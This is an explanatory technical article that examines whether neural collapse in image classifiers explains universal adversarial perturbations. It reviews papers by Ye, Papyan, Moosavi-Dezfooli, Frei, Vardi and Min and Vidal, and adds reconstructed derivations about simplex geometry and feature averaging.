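# Neural collapse and universal adversarial perturbations aimed at a network's final layers

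## What neural collapse and universal perturbations are

Neural collapse is a geometric regularity that appears late in the training of neural networks that sort images into classes. The network comes to represent all its training images of one class, such as cats, by nearly the same list of numbers in its last layers, while the lists for different classes spread as far apart as possible. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single faint pattern of pixel changes that, when added to images, makes a classifier change its prediction on most of them. The two findings came from separate lines of research, the perturbations in 2016 and the collapse in 2020. Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022) argue in *FG-UAP* that universal perturbations exist because networks collapse. If they are right, the common practice of training a classifier well past the point where it makes no more errors on its training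 images makes it less secure.

### Features, logits and the terminal phase

An image classifier of the usual kind has two parts. The feature extractor contains nearly all of the network's layers and turns an image $x$ into a vector $h(x)$, the last-layer feature. (The name is a little confusing, since this vector is the input of the last layer and not its output. Many authors call it the penultimate-layer representation.) The final linear layer has one row of weights $w_c$ and one constant $b_c$ for each class $c$, and computes a score for every class:

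$$z_c = \langle w_c, h(x)\rangle + b_c .$$

These scores are called logits, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 2,048 numbers in its last-layer feature and 1,000 logits, one for each class in the ImageNet photograph collection.

The final layer discards information when it maps the features $h(x)$ to logits. Any change to $h(x)$ that is perpendicular to every row of the layer's weight matrix leaves the logits unchanged, so a perturbation can move the features far without affecting the prediction. Pushing the features away from their usual position is therefore a different attack objective from pushing the logits.

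Training adjusts the weights of both parts to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. That probability never quite reaches 1, so the loss stays above zero even when the network classifies every training image correctly, and training can continue. The terminal phase of training begins when the error on the training set reaches zero.

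### The four regularities of neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three standard network designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, ranging from the handwritten digits of MNIST to ImageNet. They continued training into the terminal phase and tracked the positions of the training images' last-layer features relative to each other and to the final layer's weights. The same four tendencies appeared across designs and datasets.

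To state them, take $C$ classes with equally many training images in each. Let $h_{i,c}$ be the last-layer feature of image $i$ in class $c$, $\mu_c$ the class mean, $\mu_G$ the mean over all training images, and $m_c = \mu_c - \mu_G$ the centred class mean. In the formulation of Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, which stays close to the original, the tendencies are these:

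- NC1, variability collapse. Features shrink onto their class mean, $h_{i,c} \to \mu_c$. Equivalently, the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W = \mathrm{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top$ tends to zero.
- NC2, the simplex. The centred class means approach equal length, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches $-1/(C-1)$.
- NC3, alignment. The weights of each class come to point in the direction of its centred mean, $w_c/\|w_c\| - m_c/\|m_c\| \to 0$.
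- NC4, nearest class mean. The network's prediction for a feature $h$ becomes the class whose mean is closest, $\arg\min_c \|h-\mu_c\|$.

The cosine in NC2, $-1/(C-1)$, is the lowest possible average cosine between pairs of $C$ vectors. If the vectors have length 1, the squared length of their sum equals $C$ plus the sum of the cosines over all $C(C-1)$ ordered pairs. A squared length cannot be negative, so the average cosine is at least $-1/(C-1)$. In the simplex, every pair has exactly this cosine.

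With three classes the bound is $-1/2$, an angle of 120 degrees, and the centred means form an equilateral triangle:

$$m_1=(1,0),\quad m_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad m_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Under NC1, the centred feature of every training image of class 1 is $m_1$. Under NC3, the weights are $w_c=\gamma m_c$ with a common factor $\gamma>0$, and if the constants are chosen to absorb the centring, the logits of such an image are $\gamma$, $-\gamma/2$ and $-\gamma/2$. The correct class leads by $1.5\gamma$, and the two wrong classes tie. A fully collapsed network would therefore give a cat image the same score for dog as for truck. The plane splits into three 120-degree sectors, one around each class mean, so the network picks the class with the nearest mean, which is NC4. With more classes, the angles between the means narrow to about 96 degrees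 for 10 classes and barely more than 90 degrees for 1,000. The simplex needs at least $C-1$ dimensions.

NC4 follows from NC2 and NC3 by a short calculation. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$\|h-\mu_c\|^2 = \|h-\mu_G\|^2 - 2\langle h-\mu_G, m_c\rangle + \|m_c\|^2 .$$

The term $\|h-\mu_G\|^2$ is the same for every class, and so is $\|m_c\|^2$ once the centred means have equal length. The nearest class mean is therefore the one with the largest inner product $\langle h-\mu_G, m_c\rangle$. A linear layer whose rows point along the $m_c$ ranks the classes by the same inner product.

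Researchers usually measure NC1 with $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger})$, where $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means around the global mean and $\dagger$ marks a pseudoinverse. This gives the spread within classes relative to the spread between them. A low value is weak evidence for the rest of the pattern because, as *CÆNL* (2026) points out, measuring how compact the classes are cannot verify the angles of the simplex, the alignment of the weights or the nearest-mean rule. This matters here because Ye and colleagues base their argument on variability collapse alone.

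The measured quantities also don't reach zero in training of finite length, and some fall further than others. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, trained a small ResNet on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, with stochastic gradient descent, the optimizer most favourable to collapse in much of this literature. Their NC1 measure fell 99.3% from its starting value, the measure of departure from the simplex fell 63%, and the mismatch between weights and class means fell 75%.

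### How widely collapse holds

Most proofs of neural collapse use the unconstrained features model, a simplification that Mixon and colleagues and Fang and colleagues proposed independently. It drops the feature extractor and lets the optimizer set each training image's feature vector directly, as if a sufficiently large network could place its features anywhere. In this model, with balanced classes and a penalty on large weights and features, the lowest-loss solutions are collapsed under both cross-entropy and squared error. Zhu and colleagues showed that any optimization method that can escape a certain kind of saddle point will reach such a solution. These theorems explain why minimizing the loss favors collapse, but they don't cover perturbations, because the model has no images and so can't represent how changing pixels changes features.

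Newer theory models the layers that earlier theory left out. Recent work that *CÆNL* summarizes shows that collapse holds approximately at the global optima of particular regularized ResNets and transformers, and that the approximation improves with depth. The same research group had earlier found regimes of a multi-layer unconstrained features model in which lower-rank solutions achieve a lower loss than collapse. In these solutions, the class means span fewer dimensions than the simplex requires.

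On the empirical side, Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, list studies that found collapse under several other losses, in graph neural networks and in layers before the last one, and studies that carried its definitions over to large language models. Their own experiments extend an analogue of it to networks that predict continuous quantities. In intermediate layers of classifiers the effect is present but weaker, according to *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026). (Despite the name, none of this concerns "model collapse", the degradation of generative models that learn from their own output, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) takes care to explain.)

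Training does not necessarily reach a global optimum. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) observes that ordinary training procedures do not enforce the collapsed solution. *MahaVar* (2026) observes that complete collapse takes prolonged training beyond zero error, although the trend towards it appears earlier and across many architectures. Zhao and colleagues found in some 3,900 training runs that whether a network collapses also depends on its optimizer. Researchers interviewed in AIhub's *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022) say that collapse happens much more slowly on test images. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* maintains that inspection of the feature layers of deep networks does not support the idea that each class shrinks to a single point. Some of this disagreement may be about how much remaining spread a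 researcher is willing to call collapse. For the claim of Ye and colleagues, this means that nobody can assume a given pre-trained network has collapsed without measuring it.

### Perturbations for one image and for all images

Szegedy and colleagues discovered in 2013 that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. An attacker computes a separate image-specific perturbation for each image. In the most common procedure, projected gradient descent, the attacker calculates how the loss changes with each pixel, shifts every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, cuts the total change back to the permitted size, and repeats. Su and colleagues note that this can reduce accuracy to 0% for networks that have had only standard training, on unmodified images.

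The perturbation budget, $\xi$, is the maximum permitted size of the perturbation, measured by a chosen norm. Under the maximum norm ($\ell_\infty$), no pixel value may change by more than $\xi$. A typical budget is 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, or 10/255 when pixel values are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Under the Euclidean norm ($\ell_2$), the budget limits the square root of the sum of squared changes, so an attacker may change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

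A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern $v$ for all images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, which they presented at a computer vision conference the following year, formulated the search for it as two conditions. Writing $\hat k(x)$ for the predicted class, they required

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{P}_x\big(\hat k(x+v)\neq \hat k(x)\big)\ge 1-\delta ,$$

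where $\delta$ is the share of images on which the attacker accepts failure. The probability in the second condition, estimated on a set of images, is the fooling ratio. It counts changed predictions and ignores the true label, so an image that the network had wrong from the start counts as fooled if the perturbation happens to correct it.

Their algorithm starts from $v=0$ and goes through a set of images one by one. It skips any image whose prediction the current $v$ already changes. For each remaining image, it finds the smallest extra change that moves the perturbed image across the nearest decision boundary, adds that change to $v$, and shrinks the result back into the budget. It repeats this process over the whole set until the fooling ratio on those images is high enough.

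Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the algorithm on six ImageNet networks, using 10,000 training images, about ten per class. They tested the resulting patterns on the 50,000 validation images, which the algorithm had not used. They limited the patterns to a size of 10 in the maximum norm or 2,000 in the Euclidean norm. An average validation image measures about 250 and 50,000 in the same norms, so the changes are close to invisible.

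| Network | Fooling ratio, $\ell_\infty$ budget | Fooling ratio, $\ell_2$ budget | Fooling ratio of the $\ell_\infty$ pattern on the five other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% | 53.6–73.5% |

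The networks' ranking by vulnerability depends on the norm. VGG-16 is the most vulnerable of the six under the Euclidean budget but nearly the least vulnerable under the other, so comparisons of the networks' vulnerability need to specify the budget.

The right-hand column shows transfer, the success of a pattern computed on one network against another. A pattern computed for VGG-19, without access to the other networks in the group, changed more than half of each one's predictions. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, one for every two ImageNet classes, fooled GoogLeNet on over 30% of the validation set. On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation with a Euclidean length of 2,000 fooled the network on 85% of the images, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length.

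A network has many such patterns. By shuffling the order of the images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained five for GoogLeNet that were nearly perpendicular, with normalized inner products of at most 0.1. Training on perturbed images helped only a little. After five more epochs (passes through the training data) on a mixture of clean and perturbed images, a new pattern still fooled VGG-F on 76.2% of the validation set, and repeating the procedure did not help further.

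They also noticed that the network assigned most of the fooled images to a small number of classes, although the algorithm did not require this. Later authors call this label dominance. It is hard to explain with a perfect simplex alone, because every class in one has the same relation to every other. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the collapsed geometry as one that does not systematically favor confusion between particular pairs of classes. The cause of label dominance must therefore lie partly in the feature extractor or in the ways real networks fall short of full collapse.

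### The claim of Ye, Cheng and Huang

Ye and colleagues call the collapse of differences among samples "the essential reason why we can find universal perturbations". Their argument divides into three statements that experiments or mathematics could bear out or refute:

1. Collapse makes shared perturbations possible.
2. The layer in which collapse occurs is the best one to attack.
3. The more a network has collapsed, the more vulnerable it is to universal perturbations.

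They reason that a well-trained network reduces the diversity of natural images, so a perturbation that works on some images of a class will work on most of the others. This covers one class at a time, but a universal perturbation has to work on nearly all classes at once. To extend the argument, they guess in their introduction that the differences between images vanish even across classes. NC2 describes the opposite at the last layer, where the class means move to the widest angles available. A sound version of the argument therefore has to explain how one perturbation can move images out of nearly all of the tight, well-separated clusters.

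Ye and colleagues aim their attack, FG-UAP, at the last-layer features rather than the network's output. They prefer the features because that space is more "expressive" and gives the attacker more directions to choose from. Their reasoning about collapse, however, implies that the output should be the better target, since they regard it as an extreme case in which images of one class have no variance. If attacks on features do prove stronger, the additional freedom could be responsible, without any contribution from collapse. Separating the two explanations requires comparing layers that have collapsed to different degrees while keeping the rest of the attack the same.

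The idea that networks are more vulnerable the more they collapse is an inference from Su and colleagues' paper. The paper comes closest to stating it in the sentence "As long as there is NC, we can find the corresponding UAPs more easily", where NC is neural collapse and UAPs are universal perturbations. If collapse really is the essential reason for the vulnerability, some such relation should hold. It is also the claim with the most practical importance, because people who train networks can influence how far they collapse. But it conflicts with the original account by Papyan and colleagues, who listed better robustness to adversarial attack among the benefits of collapse. Su and colleagues find that hard to reconcile with how easily ordinary collapsed networks are fooled. However, Papyan and colleagues had image-specific perturbations in mind, and a network could in principle become harder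 to fool with perturbations made for individual images while becoming easier to fool with a single perturbation applied to all of them.

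## Mathematical arguments from clustered classes to a shared perturbation

Ye and colleagues argue from collapse to universal perturbations in two short paragraphs, without a derivation. They infer from the low diversity of images within a class that a subspace of perturbations contains most of the normal vectors of the decision boundaries, the directions in which an image reaches a boundary soonest. They expect a perturbation from this subspace to fool most images of a class, and rely on their guess about vanishing differences between classes to extend the effect to all classes.

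Such a subspace exists in feature space whether or not the network has collapsed. The final layer is linear, so the boundary between classes $a$ and $b$ is flat in feature space and has normal vector $w_a-w_b$, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. All these normals are differences of the same $C$ weight vectors, so they span at most $C-1$ dimensions. But an attacker changes pixels, and in pixel space the normal at an image $x$ is $J(x)^\top(w_a-w_b)$, where the Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. None of the four regularities of collapse constrains $J(x)$. If the normals of real networks do concentrate in a few dimensions of pixel space, that is a property of their Jacobians, and explanations that don't require collapse start from it.

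Inferring that a perturbation which changes the prediction for some images of a class will do the same for most of the others assumes that it shifts their feature vectors in the same way. If two images have the same feature vector and the perturbation shifts both vectors equally, they will still get the same prediction. NC1 implies that images of a class have the same feature vector before the perturbation, but not that the perturbation shifts those vectors equally.

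The argument does not extend to all classes because NC2 keeps the class means apart. If the $C$ centred class means have length $R$ and form a simplex, the distance between any two is $R\sqrt{2C/(C-1)}$, which is $1.49R$ for 10 classes and $1.41R$ for 1,000. Later in their paper, Ye and colleagues describe the loss of differences between classes as a result of their attack, but that is a separate claim and cannot serve as the attack's precondition. Treating the network's output as an extreme case of collapse does not help either, because predicted labels have no variance within a class by definition, even for a classifier that no universal perturbation could fool.

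### One shift for all classes but one

A different last step can repair the argument by showing that a single shift in feature space moves nearly all of the separated clusters into the region of one class. This calculation is a reconstruction of what Ye and colleagues' argument needs, and does not appear in their paper or the others discussed below.

Take a perfect simplex centred at zero. Every image of class $c$ has the feature $m_c$, every $m_c$ has length $R$, and the inner product of two different means is $-R^2/(C-1)$. The weights equal the class means and the constants are zero. Suppose now that a perturbation adds the same vector $s$ to the features of every image. Class $t$ then outscores the correct class $c$ when $\langle m_t-m_c,\;m_c+s\rangle>0$, which rearranges to

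$$\langle m_t,s\rangle-\langle m_c,s\rangle \;>\; \frac{C}{C-1}\,R^2 .$$

If $s$ points towards $m_t$ and has length $a$, the left-hand side becomes $aR\,C/(C-1)$, so the condition is $a>R$ for every $c\neq t$. A shift even slightly longer than $R$ therefore makes the network assign the images of all $C-1$ other classes to class $t$.

For example, in the triangle of three classes, let $m_1=(1,0)$ and $m_2=(-0.5,\,0.866)$. A shift of $(1.1,\,0)$ takes an image of class 2 to $(0.6,\,0.866)$. It then scores 0.6 for class 1 and 0.45 for class 2, so the network assigns it to class 1. Class 3 is the mirror image of class 2, so the same shift also moves its images to class 1. With a shift of $(0.9,\,0)$, the class 2 image scores 0.4 for class 1 and 0.55 for class 2, so it keeps its label, and by symmetry so does an image of class 3.

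An attacker who cares about only one class can do it more cheaply. The shortest route from $m_c$ to the boundary with class $t$ runs straight towards $m_t$ and covers half the distance between them:

$$R\sqrt{\frac{C}{2(C-1)}} .$$

This is $0.745R$ for 10 classes and $0.707R$ for 1,000. The shared shift is therefore at most 41% longer than a shift tailored to one class, however many classes there are.

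No other shared shift can fool all classes but one at a lower cost. Write $a_j=\langle m_j,s\rangle$ for each class and let $t$ be the class with the largest value. The means sum to zero, so the $a_j$ do too. By the condition above, every fooled class must have $a_c<a_t-\frac{C}{C-1}R^2$. If this holds for all $C-1$ other classes, adding up their values gives

$$-a_t=\sum_{c\neq t}a_c<(C-1)\,a_t-C R^2 ,$$

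and so $a_t>R^2$. Since $a_t$ is at most $R$ times the length of $s$, the shift must be longer than $R$. The limit is attainable only in the direction of $m_t$.

The same reasoning implies a strong form of label dominance when the classes form a perfect simplex and the perturbation acts as a shared shift. For any such shift, let $t$ be the class that gains most. Images in class $t$ then keep their label, and every image that the shift fools ends up in class $t$. The symmetry leaves open which class dominates, since all $C$ choices of $t$ require equally large shifts.

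Fooling only some of the classes does not allow a much shorter shift. The squared length of a shift in the space spanned by the means is proportional to the sum of the $a_j^2$. Minimizing that sum shows that a shift which fools $f$ classes must be longer than $R\sqrt{Cf/((C-1)(f+1))}$. With 1,000 classes, this bound is $0.707R$ for one class, $0.954R$ for ten and $R$ for all 999.

How much of this depends on collapse? In any network with a linear final layer, a long enough shared shift in a suitable direction raises one class above all the others, so collapse isn't needed for such a shift to exist. What the simplex adds is the low price relative to a tailored shift, and NC1 makes that price the same for every image. If an image of class $c$ lies at $m_c+e$ instead of exactly at its mean, the length needed to carry it into class $t$ changes from $R$ to

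$$R+\frac{C-1}{CR}\,\langle m_c-m_t,\;e\rangle .$$

Spread within the classes makes some images easier to fool and others harder. If the spread is symmetric around the class means, a shift of length $R$ fools about half the images, and the attacker needs a longer shift to fool the rest. Tight clusters therefore help an attacker who wants a fooling ratio of 95% but hinder one who needs only 40%. NC2 hinders both attackers because it keeps the class means far apart relative to their length, so confusing them takes a longer shift.

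### From features back to pixels

The calculation assumes that the attacker can add the same vector to every image's features. Neural collapse doesn't guarantee this, because it fixes the features $h(x)$ of the training images but not how those features change when a pixel changes. For a small pattern $v$, the features of image $x$ change by approximately $J(x)v$. The repaired argument requires $J(x)v$ to be nearly the same vector for most images, and that vector to be longer than $R$ for some pattern within the perturbation budget.

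A network can show complete neural collapse and still resist small perturbations of its training images. Suppose a feature extractor finds the training image closest to its input and outputs that image's class mean. On the training set, this extractor satisfies all four regularities exactly, provided the class means form a simplex and the classifier weights match them. Yet changing its prediction on a training image takes a perturbation at least half as long as the distance to the nearest training image of another class, which makes the network about as robust on those images as the data allow. More generally, if features stayed at the class mean throughout a small region around each image, $J(x)$ would be zero there and perturbations within the region would have no effect. Vulnerability to small perturbations therefore requires features that vary near the images.

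The length $R$ alone does not determine the size of the pixel perturbation, because multiplying all features by ten and dividing the weights by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but makes $R$ ten times larger. $R$ has to be compared with the distance that a perturbation of the permitted size can move the features, and this comparison requires measurements on images.

A universal perturbation does not have to shift the features of every class by the same vector. One pixel pattern could push cats towards dogs and trucks towards ships, and still be universal as long as most images crossed some boundary. The separate shifts could then be as short as $0.707R$ each. A rigid shared shift would also preserve the distances between classes, so if measurements showed the features of perturbed images from different classes moving closer together, the pattern could not be shifting them all equally.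 The simplex calculation shows that well-separated clusters are compatible with universal perturbations, but a theory that explains why trained networks have universal perturbations must include the inputs and the training process.

### A shared perturbation that training provably creates

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) develops such a theory for small networks. It studies data in $d$ dimensions that come in $k$ clusters. Each cluster has a mean $\mu_j$ of length $\sqrt d$, random Gaussian noise around it and a label $y_j$ of $+1$ or $-1$. A label usually covers many clusters, as the label "animal" would cover cats, horses and frogs. The means must be nearly perpendicular, and the number of clusters must not be too large. It can grow roughly like $\sqrt d$ with the most noise that the assumptions allow, and almost like $d$ with very little noise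 and exactly perpendicular means.

The network has two layers. Its hidden neurons use the ReLU activation, computing $\max(0,\,w_j^\top x+b_j)$, and the output is a weighted sum of these values whose sign gives the predicted label. Frei and colleagues consider gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They rely on an earlier theorem that applies once such a network classifies all its training data correctly and its loss is low enough. If training then continues forever, as in an idealized terminal phase, the weights grow without limit, while their direction approaches a solution of the optimality conditions for a margin problem, that of finding the smallest weights that give every training example an output of at least 1 on the correct side.

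Frei and colleagues construct a robust network for these data by giving each cluster its own neuron, with weights $4\mu_j/d$ and a bias of $-2$. Each neuron is active on its own cluster and inactive on the others. In high dimensions, an attacker needs a perturbation longer than $\sqrt d/8$ to flip the network's output. No classifier could do better by more than a constant factor, since the clusters are only about $\sqrt d$ apart.

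Their Theorem 4.2 shows that training leads somewhere else. Suppose that each label covers at least a fixed share of the clusters. Then, with high probability over the training data, there is one vector

$$z=\eta\sum_{j=1}^{k}y_j\,\mu_j,\qquad \eta>0,\qquad \|z\|\ \text{of order at most}\ \sqrt{d/k},$$

such that $x-yz$ gets the opposite sign from $x$ for nearly every new example $x$ with label $y$. The vector is shorter than the robust network's tolerance by a factor of about $\sqrt k$. It depends on the clusters and their labels, and not on the example or on which of the possible networks training has reached, so it also transfers from one trained network to another. The result holds for every width and every initialization from which the loss becomes small enough. Meanwhile the network classifies new clean examples almost perfectly.

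A linear classifier shows where the factor $\sqrt k$ comes from. If the cluster means are exactly perpendicular and the weights are $w=\frac1d\sum_j y_j\mu_j$, the centre of a positive cluster has score $\langle w,\mu_j\rangle=1$, because only its own term contributes. All $k$ terms contribute to the length of $w$, which is $\sqrt{k/d}$. Dividing the score by this length gives the distance from the centre to the boundary, $\sqrt{d/k}$. The shortest attack moves the input by $1/k$ of every cluster mean at once, and the classifier adds up the effects of these tiny moves. With a million dimensions and 400 clusters, the means have length 1,000 and a shift of length 50 reaches the boundary, whereas the guarantee for the robust network is 125.

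Most of the proof shows that the trained ReLU network behaves like this linear classifier. By the optimality conditions, each hidden neuron's weights are a combination of training examples. Frei and colleagues use this to show that the neurons that push the output up, taken together, have a sizeable component along every positive cluster, and that those that push it down have one along every negative cluster. The output at a typical example is of order 1, while a step of length $r$ along $z$ changes it by order $r\sqrt{k/d}$.

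Training can prefer such a network to the robust one because its weights are smaller. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example with $d$ training points, each of which has the value $\sqrt d$ in one coordinate and zero elsewhere. Half the points are positive and half are negative. The robust network uses one neuron per point, with weights $2x_j/d$ and a constant of $-1$. Halving the weights and dropping the constant gives the same outputs on all the training points, and the margin problem favours this version for its smaller weights. But without the constant, every point sits exactly at the threshold of all the other neurons, so a small perturbation can activate them. Adding $4/d$ times the sum of the negative points changes a positive point's output from 1 to $-1$. That perturbation has length $2\sqrt2$ in any dimension,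 whereas the robust network withstands perturbations of length up to $\sqrt d/2$.

The theorem of Vardi and colleagues, a precursor of the later one, covers nearly perpendicular training points instead of clusters. It also gives one vector that works for all of them, up to its sign. It applies only to the training points, and there must be fewer of them than input dimensions. In simulations, the effect extended beyond this limit. With up to $d^{1.5}$ random training points in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, at least 92% of the points ended up on the margin, and a single vector much shorter than $\sqrt d$ could flip all of those. Changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

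### How much of this carries over to collapse

The attacker in these theorems has to subtract $z$ from positive examples and add it to negative ones, so the perturbation is universal only up to sign. In the linear model, subtracting $z$ from every example flips the positive ones and moves the negative ones farther from the decision boundary. With equally common labels, a fixed perturbation therefore fools the model on half the data. This agrees with the simplex calculation, in which a shared shift fools the model on $C-1$ of $C$ classes and always leaves one correctly classified. That remaining class makes up half the data with two equally common classes and 0.1% with 1,000. Theorem 4.2 covers only two classes.

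A more serious difference is that Frei and colleagues assume the inputs themselves are clustered, while neural collapse concerns clusters that the network creates in its last layer. The theorem also doesn't require tight clusters. At the highest permitted noise level, a typical example lies about as far from its cluster's centre as the centre lies from zero. For a given $k$, the bound on $z$ is the same at every noise level the assumptions allow. The bound shrinks when each label covers more clusters.

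A fully collapsed classifier has one cluster of features per class. If the data had only one cluster per label, $k$ would be 2 and the theorem would give no perturbation that is small compared with $\sqrt d$. In the simplex calculation, a shared shift likewise has to be as long as a class mean. Neither result shows that having one tight cluster per class makes a classifier vulnerable to small perturbations in the space where the clusters lie. Frei and colleagues also compare the trained network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training example. On very tight clusters the two are equally accurate on clean data, but only the nearest-neighbour classifier withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. The network's weakness therefore comes from how it combines the clusters, not from their tightness.

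### Feature averaging and two ways to avoid it

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, reply to Frei and colleagues that the choice of activation function is responsible for the bias. They rescale the data so that the $K$ cluster centres have length 1, and compare two explicit classifiers. The first has one neuron pointing to the average of the positive centres and one pointing to the average of the negative centres, and it fails at a perturbation of length about $1/\sqrt K$. The second has a neuron for each centre and withstands perturbations of length up to about 0.707, which is half the distance between two centres and so close to the most that any classifier could withstand.

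To steer training towards individual centres, Min and Vidal replace the ReLU with a polynomial version,

$$\frac{\max(0,\langle x,w\rangle)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}} .$$

For an input of length 1, this equals the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between $x$ and $w$. With $p=1$, every example that activates a neuron has equal influence on its direction early in training, so the neuron turns towards the average. With $p \geq 3$, examples already close to the neuron's direction have more influence, so it settles on one cluster. The paper proves the robustness of the two classifiers and, for simplified data, the direction of these early influences. It supports with simulations, but does not prove, the conjecture that training ends at one classifier or the other.

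Later work has proved versions of both halves. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows that ordinary gradient descent on a ReLU network ends up close to the classifier with averaged centres if the initial weights are small, the second layer stays fixed and the dimension $d$ far exceeds the number of clusters $k$ (at least of order $k^{10}$). The network then misclassifies almost every example under a perturbation of length of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, in the original scaling. For the polynomial activation, *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proves that gradient flow finds a classifier with the greatest possible robustness on perpendicular Gaussian clusters, without training on adversarial examples.

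Li and colleagues also found a remedy that does not change the activation function. They gave each cluster its own label, trained a network to distinguish all $k$ clusters, and then merged its outputs into the original two classes. With these labels, gradient descent aligns each neuron with one cluster, and the merged classifier withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. This result counts against the view that collapse causes fragility. The robust network has one cluster per class, nearly perpendicular means, and weights that point along those means, which is close to the arrangement that NC1 to NC3 describe, but in the input space.

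Detailed labels alone don't guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues give a counterexample network whose weights for each cluster also include the sum of all centres on the same side. It separates the $k$ clusters almost perfectly, but perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ can still fool it. The robustness in their theorem comes from combining detailed labels with the particular solution that gradient descent reaches.

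Their experiments with real images support the same conclusion. They divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into two groups of five. In one test, they replaced the final layer of a ResNet-18 trained on all ten classes with a small two-layer network, and trained only the new network. Citing the work on neural collapse, they used the ten class means in the last-layer features as the cluster centres. After training on two labels, one for each group, each weight vector correlated about equally with all five centres in its group, whereas after training on ten labels it correlated mainly with one. When they trained whole ResNet-18 networks from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks trained on ten labels were also more accurate under attack at telling the two groups apart.

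Min and Vidal report similar gains for their activation function when a small network classifies handwritten digits as odd or even, although its neurons did not learn the individual digits as the theory predicts. These experiments used image-specific perturbations. They support feature averaging as a cause of fragility in general, but do not show how much it contributes to universal perturbations in deep networks.

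### Where averaging and collapse meet

The papers on feature averaging mention collapse only briefly. Min and Vidal remark that hidden features "collapse less" with their activation function and suspect that this is why the function helps. They mean that the features span more dimensions, which isn't the same as weaker NC1. Their construction can still be used to directly check the third statement behind FG-UAP, that more collapse brings more vulnerability. The check below is again a reconstruction, not a published result.

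The averaging network has one hidden neuron for the positive clusters, with weights $\frac1d\sum_{y_j=+1}\mu_j$, and a corresponding neuron for the negative clusters. Its last-layer feature is the pair of neuron outputs. The centre of every positive cluster produces $(1,0)$ and the centre of every negative cluster produces $(0,1)$. Noise changes these values very little when the dimension is high, so the network shows variability collapse. Its two centred class means point in opposite directions, as NC2 requires for two classes, and the output weights $(1,-1)$ line up with them, as NC3 requires. The robust network with one neuron per cluster doesn't collapse in this way. Each positive cluster activates a different neuron, so the features of the positive class remain spread over as many points as the class has clusters. The statement therefore holds for these two networks, since only the collapsed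 one is fragile.

The association between collapse and fragility disappears if the robust network is given one more layer. The network keeps its separate neurons, and the new layer has two units, one that sums the outputs of all neurons for positive clusters and one that sums those for negative clusters. The features in this new last layer are nearly identical within each class, so the network has now collapsed. But it computes the same function of the pixels as before, so it is exactly as robust. In these examples the fragility comes from averaging the clusters in the first layer, before separate neurons have detected them, and merging them after that does not reduce robustness.

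A two-layer network has only one hidden layer in which to bring the clusters of a class together, so averaging and collapse coincide there. *Neural Collapse Under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks for Orthogonally Separable Data* (Min et al., 2025) proves that gradient flow produces collapse in such networks from actual inputs, without the unconstrained features model. The proof requires a stricter condition on the data, that inputs of the same class form acute angles with each other and inputs of different classes do not. The nearly perpendicular clusters of Frei and colleagues don't meet this condition, so the two theorems together don't prove that training makes the same network both collapsed and fragile. A deep network such as ResNet-50 has many layers before the one where collapse is strongest, so it could recognize the varieties of a class separately and merge them late, or mix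 them from the start. Its last-layer features on clean images would look equally collapsed either way.

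## Explanations of universal perturbations that do not need collapse

The argument from collapse has yet to show that a small pattern can move the features of most images far enough and in a coordinated way. Four other accounts of universal perturbations start from how networks respond to changes in pixels, and none refers to collapse. The two oldest date from 2016 and 2017, before anyone had described neural collapse.

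### Boundaries that face and bend the same way

The smallest change $r(x)$ that alters the prediction for an image $x$ runs along the normal of the nearest decision boundary. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used these vectors to test whether the boundaries near different images are related. They computed $r(x)$ for validation images on CaffeNet, scaled every vector to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix. The singular values of this matrix fell quickly, whereas those of a matrix with random columns decline slowly, which shows that the vectors concentrate on a few directions.

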